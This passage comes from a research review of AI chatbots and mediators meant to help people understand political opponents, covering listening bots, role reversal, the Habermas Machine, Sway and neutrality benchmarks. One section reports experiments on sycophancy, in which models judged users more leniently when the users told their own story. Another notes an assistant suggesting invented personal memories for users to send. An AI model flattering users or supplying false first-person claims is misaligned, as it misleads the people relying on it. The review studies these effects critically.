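| Warmth toward a person who disagrees on the issue | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Rating of that person's character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Less extreme position on the issue | 0.27 | no clear difference |
| Willingness to talk to such a person | not reported | 0.29 |

Part of the listening bot's advantage came from harm done by the blunt one. On the feeling thermometer, the listening bot's lead over the blunt bot was more than twice its lead over the firefighter chat, so the blunt bot probably left people colder than no political conversation at all. There was no sign of this harm in the character ratings, which covered traits such as selfishness and intelligence.

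Both bots made people's positions less extreme than the firefighter chat did, apparently because both gave counterarguments. The bots' tone made no detectable difference to people's positions. This fits the canvassing experiment in *Listen for a change?*, where attentive listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but didn't make the canvasser's story more persuasive.

It is less clear which part of listening matters. In the first experiment, Hruschka and Appel also tried a bot that used receptive wording without the questions. It left people warmer than the blunt bot did, but no warmer than the firefighter chat. This is thin evidence that the questions matter, because the bot's effects didn't differ from those of the full listening bot. The researchers dropped it from the second experiment for that reason.

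The experiments on synthetic contact don't strengthen the case for listening. Lira Luttges and colleagues told a bot to acknowledge what was reasonable in the user's view and to ask follow-up questions. It raised warmth no more than an earlier bot without those instructions, though the two studies differed in other ways.

The listening bot also increased intellectual humility, a willingness to admit that one's knowledge is limited (d = 0.26). The researchers measured this by self-report, asking how much people agreed with statements such as being open to new information on the issue, so people may just have been echoing a conspicuously open-minded bot. The greater willingness to talk with a human opponent is also hard to interpret, because the comparison group had just talked to the blunt bot, which may have made them less willing to have such conversations.

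People copied the bot's style while talking to it, but when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, their writing was no more receptive than anyone else's.

### Can an assistant listen without giving in?

Receptive wording can become sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can be receptive without being sycophantic. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave models each story twice, once in the user's words and once in a neutral third-person version, and checked whether the models judged the user more leniently when given the user's own words. A score of 0.5 means the user's telling made no difference overall, and a higher score means it swayed the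 model in the user's favor.

Telling the models to be more receptive also made them more deferential. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. The researchers then had the models write an answer first and reword it without changing the judgment. This made the answers much more receptive, while the scores stayed close to their original levels, at 0.48 and 0.50.

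An assistant explaining an opposing view could work in the same order, deciding which of the opponents' reasons to include before softening the wording. Otherwise, it might drop the reasons the user would least like to hear in order to sound understanding. But the experiment was about moral advice, so it doesn't show whether the method would keep those reasons in an account of a political dispute.

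Making today's assistants more receptive may not help much. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of replies telling a poster they were in the wrong, with one reply in each pair reworded to be more receptive. Rewording raised quality ratings by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for replies by Reddit users but by only 0.13 for replies by AI models, probably because the models were already much more receptive than the Reddit users. The blunt bot in Hruschka and Appel's experiments therefore represents an ordinary assistant poorly, and the comparison with the firefighter chat is more useful.

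### Should users argue the other side?

Role reversal, in which people argue for a view they reject, relies on self-persuasion, the idea that people are more easily convinced by arguments they come up with themselves. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the example of asking someone who opposes stricter gun control to think of reasons why it might be reasonable. Thinking up an argument takes effort, which should make people consider it more carefully. But if the task is too hard, they may produce weak arguments or give up, and there is some evidence that the advantage of self-made arguments shrinks as the task gets harder.

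Earlier studies of classroom debates found that students who argued against their own position became less polarized. Zhu and colleagues expected the same effect when people argued with an AI. They asked most of their 527 American participants to imagine a party where an outspoken acquaintance, played by a GPT-5.1 chatbot, gives an opinion on an issue such as voting by mail, and to argue against it. Some defended their own view against an acquaintance who disagreed with them, while others had to argue for the opposing side because the acquaintance shared their view. The remaining 58 participants wrote an essay alone for one side or the other. Two weeks later, 350 participants came back and did the same kind of task on a new topic.

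The table shows the immediate results. A positive d favors the first option in the row. "Gap" is the difference in how people judged those who agreed with them and those who disagreed.

| Comparison | Smaller gap (d) | Position moved toward the other side (d) | Empathy in the moment (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI: defending one's own view vs. arguing the other side | 0.21 | 0.20 | higher, but not clearly |
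| Defending one's own view: with an AI vs. in an essay | 0.33 (not significant) | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Arguing the other side: with an AI vs. in an essay | no clear difference | no clear difference | −0.53 |

These results may reflect what each group heard. People who defended their own view heard the opposing case from the AI. People asked to argue the other side heard the AI fluently defend what they already believed, which may have discouraged them from taking the arguments they were making seriously. About 17 percent of them didn't argue against the AI at all.

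The comparisons with essays are unreliable because so few people wrote them. The researchers also made many comparisons without adjusting for the risk that some would look significant by chance. That lack of adjustment affects the finding of a relative drop in support for democratic norms among people who defended their own view with an AI (d = 0.35). People who argued the other side with an AI in both sessions supported those norms slightly more at the end than at the start.

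Role reversal may have a delayed benefit. Among people who had argued the other side with an AI, scores on a questionnaire about their general tendency to see things from other people's perspectives rose between the two sessions. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "sleeper effect," in which people forget the AI's arguments sooner than their own. But they hadn't planned this analysis, and only ten essay writers were available for comparison. The rise was small (0.17 standard deviations of individual changes), and there was no significant change over the whole study. About a third of participants didn't return.

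The study also compared adversarial debate, in which the bot kept trying to win, with collaborative discussion, in which it looked for common ground. People who argued the other side did better in the discussion, with a smaller gap and more empathy (d of about 0.26 for each). For people who defended their own view, the style of dialogue made no significant difference.

That seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's finding that a blunt bot left people colder. The results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues' debating bot was less harsh. It ended every conversation by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, so even the people it had tried to beat got some acknowledgment. Hruschka and Appel had told their blunt bot to avoid such acknowledgments.

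Arguing the other side may work better when nobody argues back. Gamba and colleagues found a lasting shift in positions among people who wrote the opposing case on their own. An assistant could similarly ask a user to write the other side's case, then help improve it rather than rebut it.

The instructions users get for arguing the other side also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes research by Rhia Catapano and colleagues, who found that self-persuasion can move people from entrenched views but that taking an opponent's perspective can undermine it. The researchers attribute this to people who imagine an opponent coming up with arguments that fit the opponent's values and clash with their own.

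This finding implies that arguing the other side can persuade users without helping them understand their opponents. A gun owner asked to argue for licensing might say that careful owners like him would easily pass the test, and half convince himself. But if most supporters of licensing are thinking about school shootings, he still doesn't know why they support it. An assistant meant to improve understanding should ask the user for opponents' actual reasons, even if this makes the user less likely to change position.

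### Does disagreement make people dig in?

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no sign that arguing with people about a mild topic made them more sure of what they already thought, which is a risk with an assistant that argues with its users. They had 83 people, mostly in their twenties, spend five minutes discussing whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot always opposed the participant, another always agreed, and a third gave arguments for both sides. Afterward, 59 percent of those who talked to the opposing bot changed their answer, compared with 33 percent for the agreeing bot and 31 percent for the balanced one.

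The difference between the opposing and agreeing bots was not statistically significant. The high rates of change for the other two bots suggest that many people had no firm opinion to begin with. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as a change.

Participants then discussed the same topic with someone who was secretly a member of the research team. This person disagreed with them at first and gradually moved toward agreement. People who had talked with the agreeing bot used agreeing phrases in 49 percent of their replies, while people who had talked with the opposing bot used them in 31 percent. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the bot's style didn't carry over to another conversation, but that conversation was on a different topic. Song and colleagues also treated each reply as separate evidence, although each person contributed about six, which makes the difference look more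 certain than it is.

People trusted the opposing bot least, partly because its instructions required it to disagree with whatever they said. When people came around to its view, it switched sides, and one participant called it unreliable for this reason. An assistant that presents the other side's case should keep presenting the same case, even if the user starts to agree with it.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes stronger claims about people becoming more entrenched in their views. In the experiment, 336 Americans discussed defense spending with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases, or stayed neutral. The persuasive bots appealed to values, such as avoiding waste, and stated no false facts. Support for spending rose slightly among people who talked with the bot that argued for increases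 and fell among those who talked with either of the others. The bot that argued for cuts did not lower support significantly more than the neutral one.

Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the bot that argued for cuts and more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases, which they call a backfire effect. However, the liberals counted as resisting were those whose answers did not change, and many of them had chosen a very low level of spending to begin with. Keeping the same answer is different from becoming more extreme, so the table counts only people who moved away from the bot's position and compares them with people who moved in the same direction after talking to the neutral bot.

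| Group | Moved away from the opposing bot's position | Moved the same way after the neutral bot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, bot for cuts | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals, bot for increases | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

By this measure, there was no backfire among liberals, and the difference among conservatives was three people. The study may still underestimate backfire, because the researchers excluded anyone who sent fewer than six messages or didn't finish, and people annoyed by the bot may have been more likely to quit.

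Some conversations went badly. One conservative swore at the bot three times, and the bot repeated its case for moving military money to education. When the bot suggested to another conservative that the savings could pay for border security, that person started talking about illegal immigration and ended up wanting more defense spending. In both conversations, the bot kept arguing when it could have asked what the person was worried about.

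In the larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, disagreeing bots neither hardened nor softened people's positions, whereas Hruschka and Appel, Zhu and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all observed softening. The conversations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were short, and the bots may not have argued hard enough to change anyone's mind. There is little evidence that polite disagreement from an AI makes people more extreme, and somewhat better evidence that rude disagreement makes them dislike their opponents more.

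### A worked exchange

These findings suggest that the assistant should listen first, then explain the other side, and only then ask the user to argue for it. In the invented example below, the user supports rent control and wants to know why anyone would oppose it.

| Step | What the assistant writes | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge | "I can see why you want families to be able to stay near their schools and friends." | Tested. With counterarguments, receptive wording left people warmer than blunt wording did, but no warmer than an unrelated chat. |
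| 2. Ask | "What worries you most about leaving rents to the market?" | Tested only together with step 1. The combination left people warmer than an unrelated chat. |
| 3. Present the opposing reasons | "Many opponents want cheaper housing too. They think landlords would build less, so newcomers would struggle to find a home. Others think owners should be free to set their own prices." | Partly tested. Counterarguments made positions less extreme, but the researchers didn't check whether people learned the reasons. |
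| 4. Have the user restate them | "How would you put their case so that one of them would say you had got it right?" | Not tested in this form. The nearest evidence comes from people who wrote the other side's case alone. |

In the third step, the assistant reports what opponents think without claiming to agree. The bots in the experiments usually argued for a position as if it were their own, so a neutral report might change people's positions less. That would not matter if users still learned the opponents' reasons.

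Misunderstandings would show up in the fourth step. Suppose the user writes that opponents care more about landlords' profits than about tenants. The assistant could say that she has left out the concern about newcomers and given a motive many opponents would reject, and then ask her to try again. It shouldn't praise her answer or start defending rent control.

The assistant could also be wrong about what opponents would accept, since language models tend to exaggerate the differences between political groups. A better check would be to skip the fourth step for a random half of users, ask everyone a week later to make the case against rent control, and have real opponents of rent control rate the answers without knowing who had practiced.

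## Can an assistant help two opponents understand each other?

In most of the experiments described so far, an AI took the opponent's place. An AI can also mediate between people who disagree by rewording their messages, drafting a statement they might all accept, or guiding their conversation. Users then learn from real opponents instead of an AI's imitation, which could be a caricature. These tools can make people feel better understood, and some seem to bring opinions closer together, but the reported results don't show whether people could explain each other's views afterward.

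### Rewording messages

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test from October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The study recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't to discuss gun policy by text. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

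The assistant stepped in at that person's first message of more than four words, and then at every second turn. It offered three new versions of the message: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. If someone wrote, "New laws are pointless, criminals ignore them," the assistant might suggest, "It sounds like you want fewer people to get hurt. I worry that criminals would ignore new laws." The user could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original.

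When the assistant had intervened at least once, the users' partners rated the conversation about 4 points higher out of 100 on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. The users themselves gave no higher ratings, probably because nobody was rewording the messages they received.

Both people became more willing to respect their opponents' views and let them argue their case. Among partners, this willingness rose by about 2.5 points, or 6 points in full-length conversations. Only 44 percent of participants had conversations that long. The 6-point figure is valid only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed, an assumption the researchers tested and found reasonable.

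The assistant had no detectable effect on anyone's position on gun laws. Argyle and colleagues saw this as reassuring, because a tool that rewrites political messages could easily push people in one direction. The rewording changed the tone of messages but not their mix of topics. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effects.

A person can feel understood without being understood. The assistant could write an accurate restatement for a user who had barely read the partner's message, and the partner would take it as a sign of attention. This problem has probably grown because newer models write better restatements. Asking users to restate the partner's point themselves, and letting the partner correct them, would be slower but would reveal misunderstandings.

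Later assistants have done more than adjust tone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), an assistant had instructions to bring new examples, policy ideas and stories into a conversation. One sample suggestion was a first-person memory of feeling conflicted while learning about evolution at school. A user with no such memory could send it anyway, and the other person would then believe something false about the user.

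*Beyond argumentation* compared several kinds of AI help in two experiments with 5,000 participants on American policy disputes. An AI that asked people to explain the arguments for their position moderated extreme views on one gun policy more than an AI that helped with emotions or corrected grammar. In the second experiment, people with extreme views also gave more to causes across party lines. Asking people for their arguments may therefore change their positions more than making their wording polite.

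### How the Habermas Machine drafts common ground

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, looks for a statement that a group of people who disagree can endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about reasoned public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

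Participants worked in groups of up to five and never talked to each other directly. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's written opinion.
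4. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and showed the group the leading drafts. Participants ranked these themselves to choose a winner.
5. Each person wrote a critique of the winner, and the system used the critiques to produce revised statements.
6. Participants ranked the revised statements, then chose between the best of them and the original winner.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did most to make the statements popular. The invented example below shows predicted rankings for a group of five.

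| Members | Keep the age at 18 | Try 16 in local elections first | Lower the age to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| One | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Two | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Only one member ranks the local trial first, but it wins because it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two in a direct comparison. If that member slightly preferred keeping the age at 18, that statement would beat both of the others instead. The method can find a compromise when the members' rankings allow one, but it can also return the majority's view.

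Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56 percent, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The machine also produced a statement in seconds, compared with minutes for a human mediator.

Groups were less divided after using the machine, while groups that only exchanged opinions showed no change in agreement. The share of groups that agreed unanimously nearly doubled after using the machine, according to *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?* (Carlson, 2026), a review for the Constructive Dialogue Institute, an American nonprofit that trains students to talk across differences. Tessler and colleagues replicated their main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK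 population.

### Does agreeing on a statement show understanding?

People can endorse the same statement without knowing why others endorse it. In the voting-age example, a supporter of votes at 16 could accept the local trial and still think everyone on the other side dislikes teenagers. Groups that only exchanged opinions didn't move closer together, while groups that worked with the machine did. But people in the opinion-exchange groups saw what the others thought, so they may have learned as much about their opponents as people who used the machine, or more.

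*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by the developers, reports that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is encouraging, but it is only self-reported.

It is also unclear which participants changed their positions. In a group of five whose positions on a seven-point scale are 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2, the gap between the two sides would shrink from four points to two if the minority moved to 4. It would shrink by the same amount if the majority moved to 4 instead. The paper's abstract reports that participants converged on a shared perspective, but not whether that perspective was closer to the majority's original view.

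The evidence about the statements themselves is better. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised drafts gave minority opinions extra weight. The developers also found no relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs. These results make it less likely that the machine favored the majority. But people in the minority could still be the ones who change their minds, even if the statements give their opinions extra weight.

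In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the researchers didn't measure how participants' attitudes toward each other changed, so the machine may have produced acceptable wording without addressing the underlying conflict. He also argues that isolated people writing to a machine aren't deliberating, because people discover each other's values through friction. And if users assume an AI is neutral, they may examine its statements less critically.

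Other critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe (2025) argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organized around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that designers build in a view of what discussion is for when they choose the training data, what to optimize and how to combine rankings.

The developers accept part of this criticism. They write that private mediation may fail to build trust and empathy, and that optimizing for endorsement in large groups could produce bland statements. But they argue that people may be more honest when nobody else sees their opinion, and that software can include far more people than a meeting can. They suggest that a statement could describe what a group agrees and disagrees about.

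A statement that reports both where a group agrees and why it disagrees would be more useful for understanding opponents. On the voting age, it might report that everyone wants teenagers to take an interest in politics, that some members think voting early builds the habit, and that others think 16-year-olds depend too much on their parents to vote freely. The system could then ask each side whether the statement gives its reasons fairly, instead of asking everyone whether they agree with all of it.

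The second model would still have to make accurate predictions about each person. The developers warn that it may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to express themselves, and they suggest showing users its predictions so they can correct them. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites research in which certain groups were much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those groups are mostly on one side of a dispute, that side will have less influence on the statement.

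### Sway and live conversations between students

Sway, a free chat platform, lets opponents talk to each other directly, which the Habermas Machine does not. Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, developed Sway for teaching and describe it in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*. An instructor chooses topics, students give their opinions, and the software tries to pair each student with one who disagrees.

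An AI called Guide joins each pair's text chat. It asks for clearer arguments, points out hidden assumptions, supplies facts and tries to calm tense moments. When a message contains unconstructive language, Sway suggests a more respectful version. If the student dismisses the suggestion, Guide steps in. Sway flagged fewer than 0.4 percent of more than 250,000 messages. The assistant in the gun-policy experiment, by contrast, offered rewording whatever the tone.

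More than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used Sway, according to Heterodox Academy (2026), which promotes open inquiry in universities and helped develop the platform. The main results come from more than 10,000 pairs of opinions recorded before and after a chat. Of students who began at one end of the opinion scale, 56 percent finished with a more moderate view. The share of students with extreme positions fell by 23 percent.

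Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* adds that about 45 percent of students said they had changed their minds about something, and that partners' opinions moved about 1.5 points closer on a seven-point scale.

Neither report describes a comparison group, so the figures don't show how much of the change Sway caused. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, because students at the end of a scale can only stay there or become more moderate. Sway also chooses partners whose first answers differ, so if people answer a little differently each time, partners will tend to look closer the second time even if the chat had no effect.

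The two figures on extreme views suggest that many students moved to an extreme while others moved away from one. Suppose 100 students start at an extreme and 56 leave it, so 44 remain. If the total at an extreme falls by 23 percent, to 77, then about 33 other students must have moved to one. This assumes that both figures cover the same students and define "extreme" the same way, but it shows why the net change is more informative than the 56 percent.

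Even a comparison with students who had no chat wouldn't show what the AI contributed, because conversations between opponents often go well without software, as the studies of structured contact found. To isolate Guide's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign some pairs to chat without it. It is even harder to know what helped in classes that use Sway alongside other activities, such as the gender courses described in *Now I Want to Listen More*.

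Opinion change isn't the most relevant outcome either. Stone, an economist who used Sway in a class of 22 students, said Sway was meant to build respect and understanding rather than change minds (Jones, *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin*). In a pilot study that Carlson describes, 120 people reported being better able to understand someone they disagreed with after one 30-minute chat, though this result is also self-reported.

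Sway measures understanding more directly, with a quiz on the partner's arguments that students take after each chat. Instructors receive a report on how well students understood each other. Heterodox Academy's two reports give no overall quiz scores. Even a high score would be hard to interpret on its own, because a student could have guessed the partner's reasons beforehand. Giving half the students a similar quiz before the chat would show how much of the score came from the chat itself.

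In 2025, the Arthur Vining Davis Foundations gave Heterodox Academy $341,647 to expand Sway and fund research that may provide better evidence, including a large study of how well students understand competing arguments. A randomized trial would be practical. *Promoting Students’ Engagement in Civil Dialogue* describes a trial of another student program. The researchers ran it because the volunteers in their pilot might have been unusually open to other views.

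The evidence that students see Guide as fair is stronger. In a survey of more than 3,500 students, 87 percent agreed that it treated both sides with equal respect, and 3 percent disagreed. More than 600 Americans with varied politics read real transcripts and saw no overall bias toward either side, though they noticed bias when researchers added it on purpose. However, Carlson warns that an AI mediator that treats every position as equally legitimate may make an unsupported factual claim look as credible as a well-supported one.

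It is also unknown whether students can later manage without the mediator. When Cullen and DiBella announced Sway, one reader asked whether disagreeing by text teaches people to disagree in person. Cullen replied that he expected the skills to carry over and planned to test this.

### Moderators that only manage the discussion

An automated moderator can be useful even if it does less than Guide. In the online deliberative poll on climate and energy, for example, software divided speaking time among members and prompted quiet ones to speak.

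*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites a study by Gelauff and colleagues (2023) that compared automated and human moderation on Stanford's platform. Participants rated the two about equally on several questions, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments and whether they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. This suggests that software can replace a human moderator. But the comparison doesn't show that either kind of moderator improves understanding, since a group without one might have given similar ratings.

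### How do go-betweens compare with a one-to-one chat?

The table compares these designs with a private conversation in which an AI explains or plays the other side.

| Design | What users can learn about opponents | Who receives their views | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording assistant | One real opponent's views, perhaps in words the AI wrote | The partner and the AI | The sender, who can reject suggestions |
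| Habermas Machine | What a group can jointly accept | The AI, which passes on a combined statement | The AI drafts, and participants rank and critique |
| Sway | One classmate's reasons and answers to questions | The classmate and the AI; instructors see anonymous summaries | The student, though Sway blocks insults |
| Automated moderator | Several people's views in their own words | The whole group | Each speaker |
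| One-to-one chat | The AI's account of what opponents think | The AI | The AI |

A go-between can help users most when they want to know what a particular person thinks. If Guide misunderstands a classmate, she can correct it, whereas in a one-to-one chat no opponent is present to do so. But one classmate may not be typical of her side. An assistant with good survey data could give a more representative account, so the two approaches would work well together.

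Privacy makes the choice harder. Students may hold back an unpopular opinion from a classmate who could repeat it, yet tell an AI things they would tell nobody else. Carlson therefore considers one-to-one AI partners the greatest risk to sensitive data. The Habermas Machine hides individual opinions from the rest of the group, but its operator still has them.

Carlson ranks AI mediators as less risky overall than AI conversation partners, which can persuade users or present caricatures of their opponents. This ranking is reasonable, but it isn't based on an experiment comparing the two. Such an experiment could randomly assign people to talk with an opponent through an AI mediator, with the same opponent directly, or with an AI alone. Everyone would then take the Ideological Turing Test on the issue they discussed.

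## Do today's assistants give users a fair account of the other side?

Today's assistants usually give an incomplete account of the other side. When people ask about a divisive policy, most assistants write answers that both sides can accept, though liberals tend to like them somewhat better. But the answers leave out many of the views people hold, and they tilt toward the user's side once the assistant knows it. Nearly all the tests of this used American questions and judges.

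### What would a fair answer be?

One way to test for fairness is to send an assistant two requests that differ only in the side they take, such as "Make the case for closing the city center to cars" and "Make the case against." If one answer is three confident paragraphs and the other is two hedged sentences with a warning, the assistant favors a side. Developers run these paired-prompt tests on their own models. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclose little about how their neutrality tests work, and that the tests cover only the American split between liberals and conservatives and use no human judges.

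A second measure is coverage. An answer has Overton pluralism if it covers the whole range of reasonable views on a question. The term comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) and refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the OvertonScore. The score is the share of distinct views on a question whose holders feel that the answer represents them, averaged over all questions, so a perfect score is 1.

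On gun control, for instance, researchers found six distinct views among Americans. Suppose an answer covered only the most common view, that stricter laws would reduce violence (61 percent of people), and one mixed position (5 percent). It would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the share of people who hold it would raise the score to 0.66.

Stray and colleagues propose a third measure, balanced approval. They ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer. They first discard any answer that does worse than another with one side and no better with the other. From the rest, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. The first step is needed because an answer that both sides dislike equally also has no gap.

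The invented example below applies all three measures to the question about cars. Suppose there are four views: close the center for cleaner air, close it once the buses improve, keep it open for the shops, and keep it open for disabled people who depend on a car. Approval runs from 0 to 1.

| What the assistant does | Paired prompts | Coverage | Approval (for / against closing) |
|---|---|---|---|
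| Declines politely, in the same words for everyone | Equal | 0 of 4 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Gives the main argument on each side | Equal | 2 of 4 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Gives all four views, but argues best for closing | Unequal | 4 of 4 | 0.75 / 0.55 |

The first assistant treats both sides identically but gives users no information. The third covers everyone's views, but people who want to keep the center open will notice which side it favors.

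Real models show a similar conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models on 15 political questions and found that models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that readers in an earlier study had rated less neutral (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, that could easily be chance. But they plausibly suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it omits minority views. Higher coverage can also lower approval, since adding one group's view may annoy another group, and long answers are harder to read.

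Coverage probably matters most for understanding opponents, because a reader can't learn a reason that the answer leaves out. For coverage and approval, the right people also do the judging, since each side rates how the answer treats its own view. But none of the three measures tests the reader, so an answer could do well on all of them and leave a user no better at stating what opponents believe.

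### How do current assistants score?

Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion, immigration and taxes on the wealthy. The prompts came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Raters didn't know which model had written each answer. The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response," on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is "agree." The last column shows the share of issues on which no other answer won more approval from one side without winning less from the other.

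| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok pleased both sides almost equally on average, but there was nearly always another answer that would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's lean also varied widely by topic, from liberal on abortion to conservative on deportation.

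The last row shows the most useful result for designers. The researchers told GPT 5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. This instruction removed the lean and produced the most balanced of the unbeaten answers on 12 of the 20 issues. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores in the other rows may be out of date, but the same instruction would be easy to try on the newer models.

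Balanced answers lower approval only slightly on average. People gave about 0.75 to an answer that argued only for their own side and 0.68 or 0.69 to a balanced one. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers asked whether the answer was fair. The drop in approval was larger on some issues. When the answer included the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving police funds to social services. Answers to angry prompts also got lower approval than answers to neutral ones, so assistants do worse with the users who may most need a fair account.

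Scores for coverage are much lower. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 1,208 Americans wrote their own views on 60 questions and rated how well answers from eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, represented them. The researchers grouped people by which of one another's statements they agreed with, and counted a view as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer failed to represent about six in ten of the views. Choosing the best of the eight models' answers for each view would raise the score only to 0.69.

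The models missed common opinions as well as unusual ones. They averaged 0.48 on the weighted score, while an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52. The researchers suggest that large groups vary more in how they rate an answer, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. Ratings may vary because people who share a position have different reasons for it.

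Newer models may not be much better. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) report in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* that GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 on the same questions. But they explicitly asked it for several perspectives, and an AI rather than people judged its answers, so the small improvement may not be real.

Both kinds of rating could also partly measure how much people liked the answer. Stray and colleagues asked raters separately about approval, bias, fairness and whether the answer included their own view, and the responses all rose and fell together. Someone who dislikes an answer may therefore say it left out their view even when it didn't.

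### Can a model learn to cover more views?

Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score depends mainly on coverage, which is the number of items on a reference list of perspectives that match a perspective in the answer. Each perspective in the answer can match only one item, so a vague sentence can't count as several views.

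The program also gives a smaller reward for uniqueness, the share of perspectives in the answer that are distinct from one another, and a little for following the required format. Suppose the reference list has six views. A model gives five perspectives, three of which match the list, and two of the five say nearly the same thing. Coverage is 3/6, or 0.5, and uniqueness is 4/5, or 0.8. With the weights that the researchers chose, the reward is roughly 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.99, plus up to 0.2 for format. (The real program awards points in steps.)

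Training improved coverage. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.34 on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions when a prompt asked for multiple perspectives. After training, it scored 0.43 without such a prompt, close to the score of the much larger GPT-5.4. Its answers were also shorter than those of the untrained models.

Without the reward for uniqueness, answers kept getting longer as training went on, because each extra perspective was another chance of a match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a model can look more pluralistic simply by adding views that nobody supports. This would mislead users about what the other side believes.

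The reference list comes from a dataset of perspectives that a language model generated and people later reviewed, so the trained model has partly learned to match another model's description of what people think. The gain on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions is more convincing because those views came from real people, although an AI again did the judging.

### Do models make opponents sound alike?

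Different assistants also tend to give the same few arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, versus 3 percent of the models'.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to achieve total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others wrote that ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures, that advertising sustains the obsession, or that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

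When the researchers asked for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together produced 74 percent, including nearly every argument made by several people but only 68 percent of those made by only one person.

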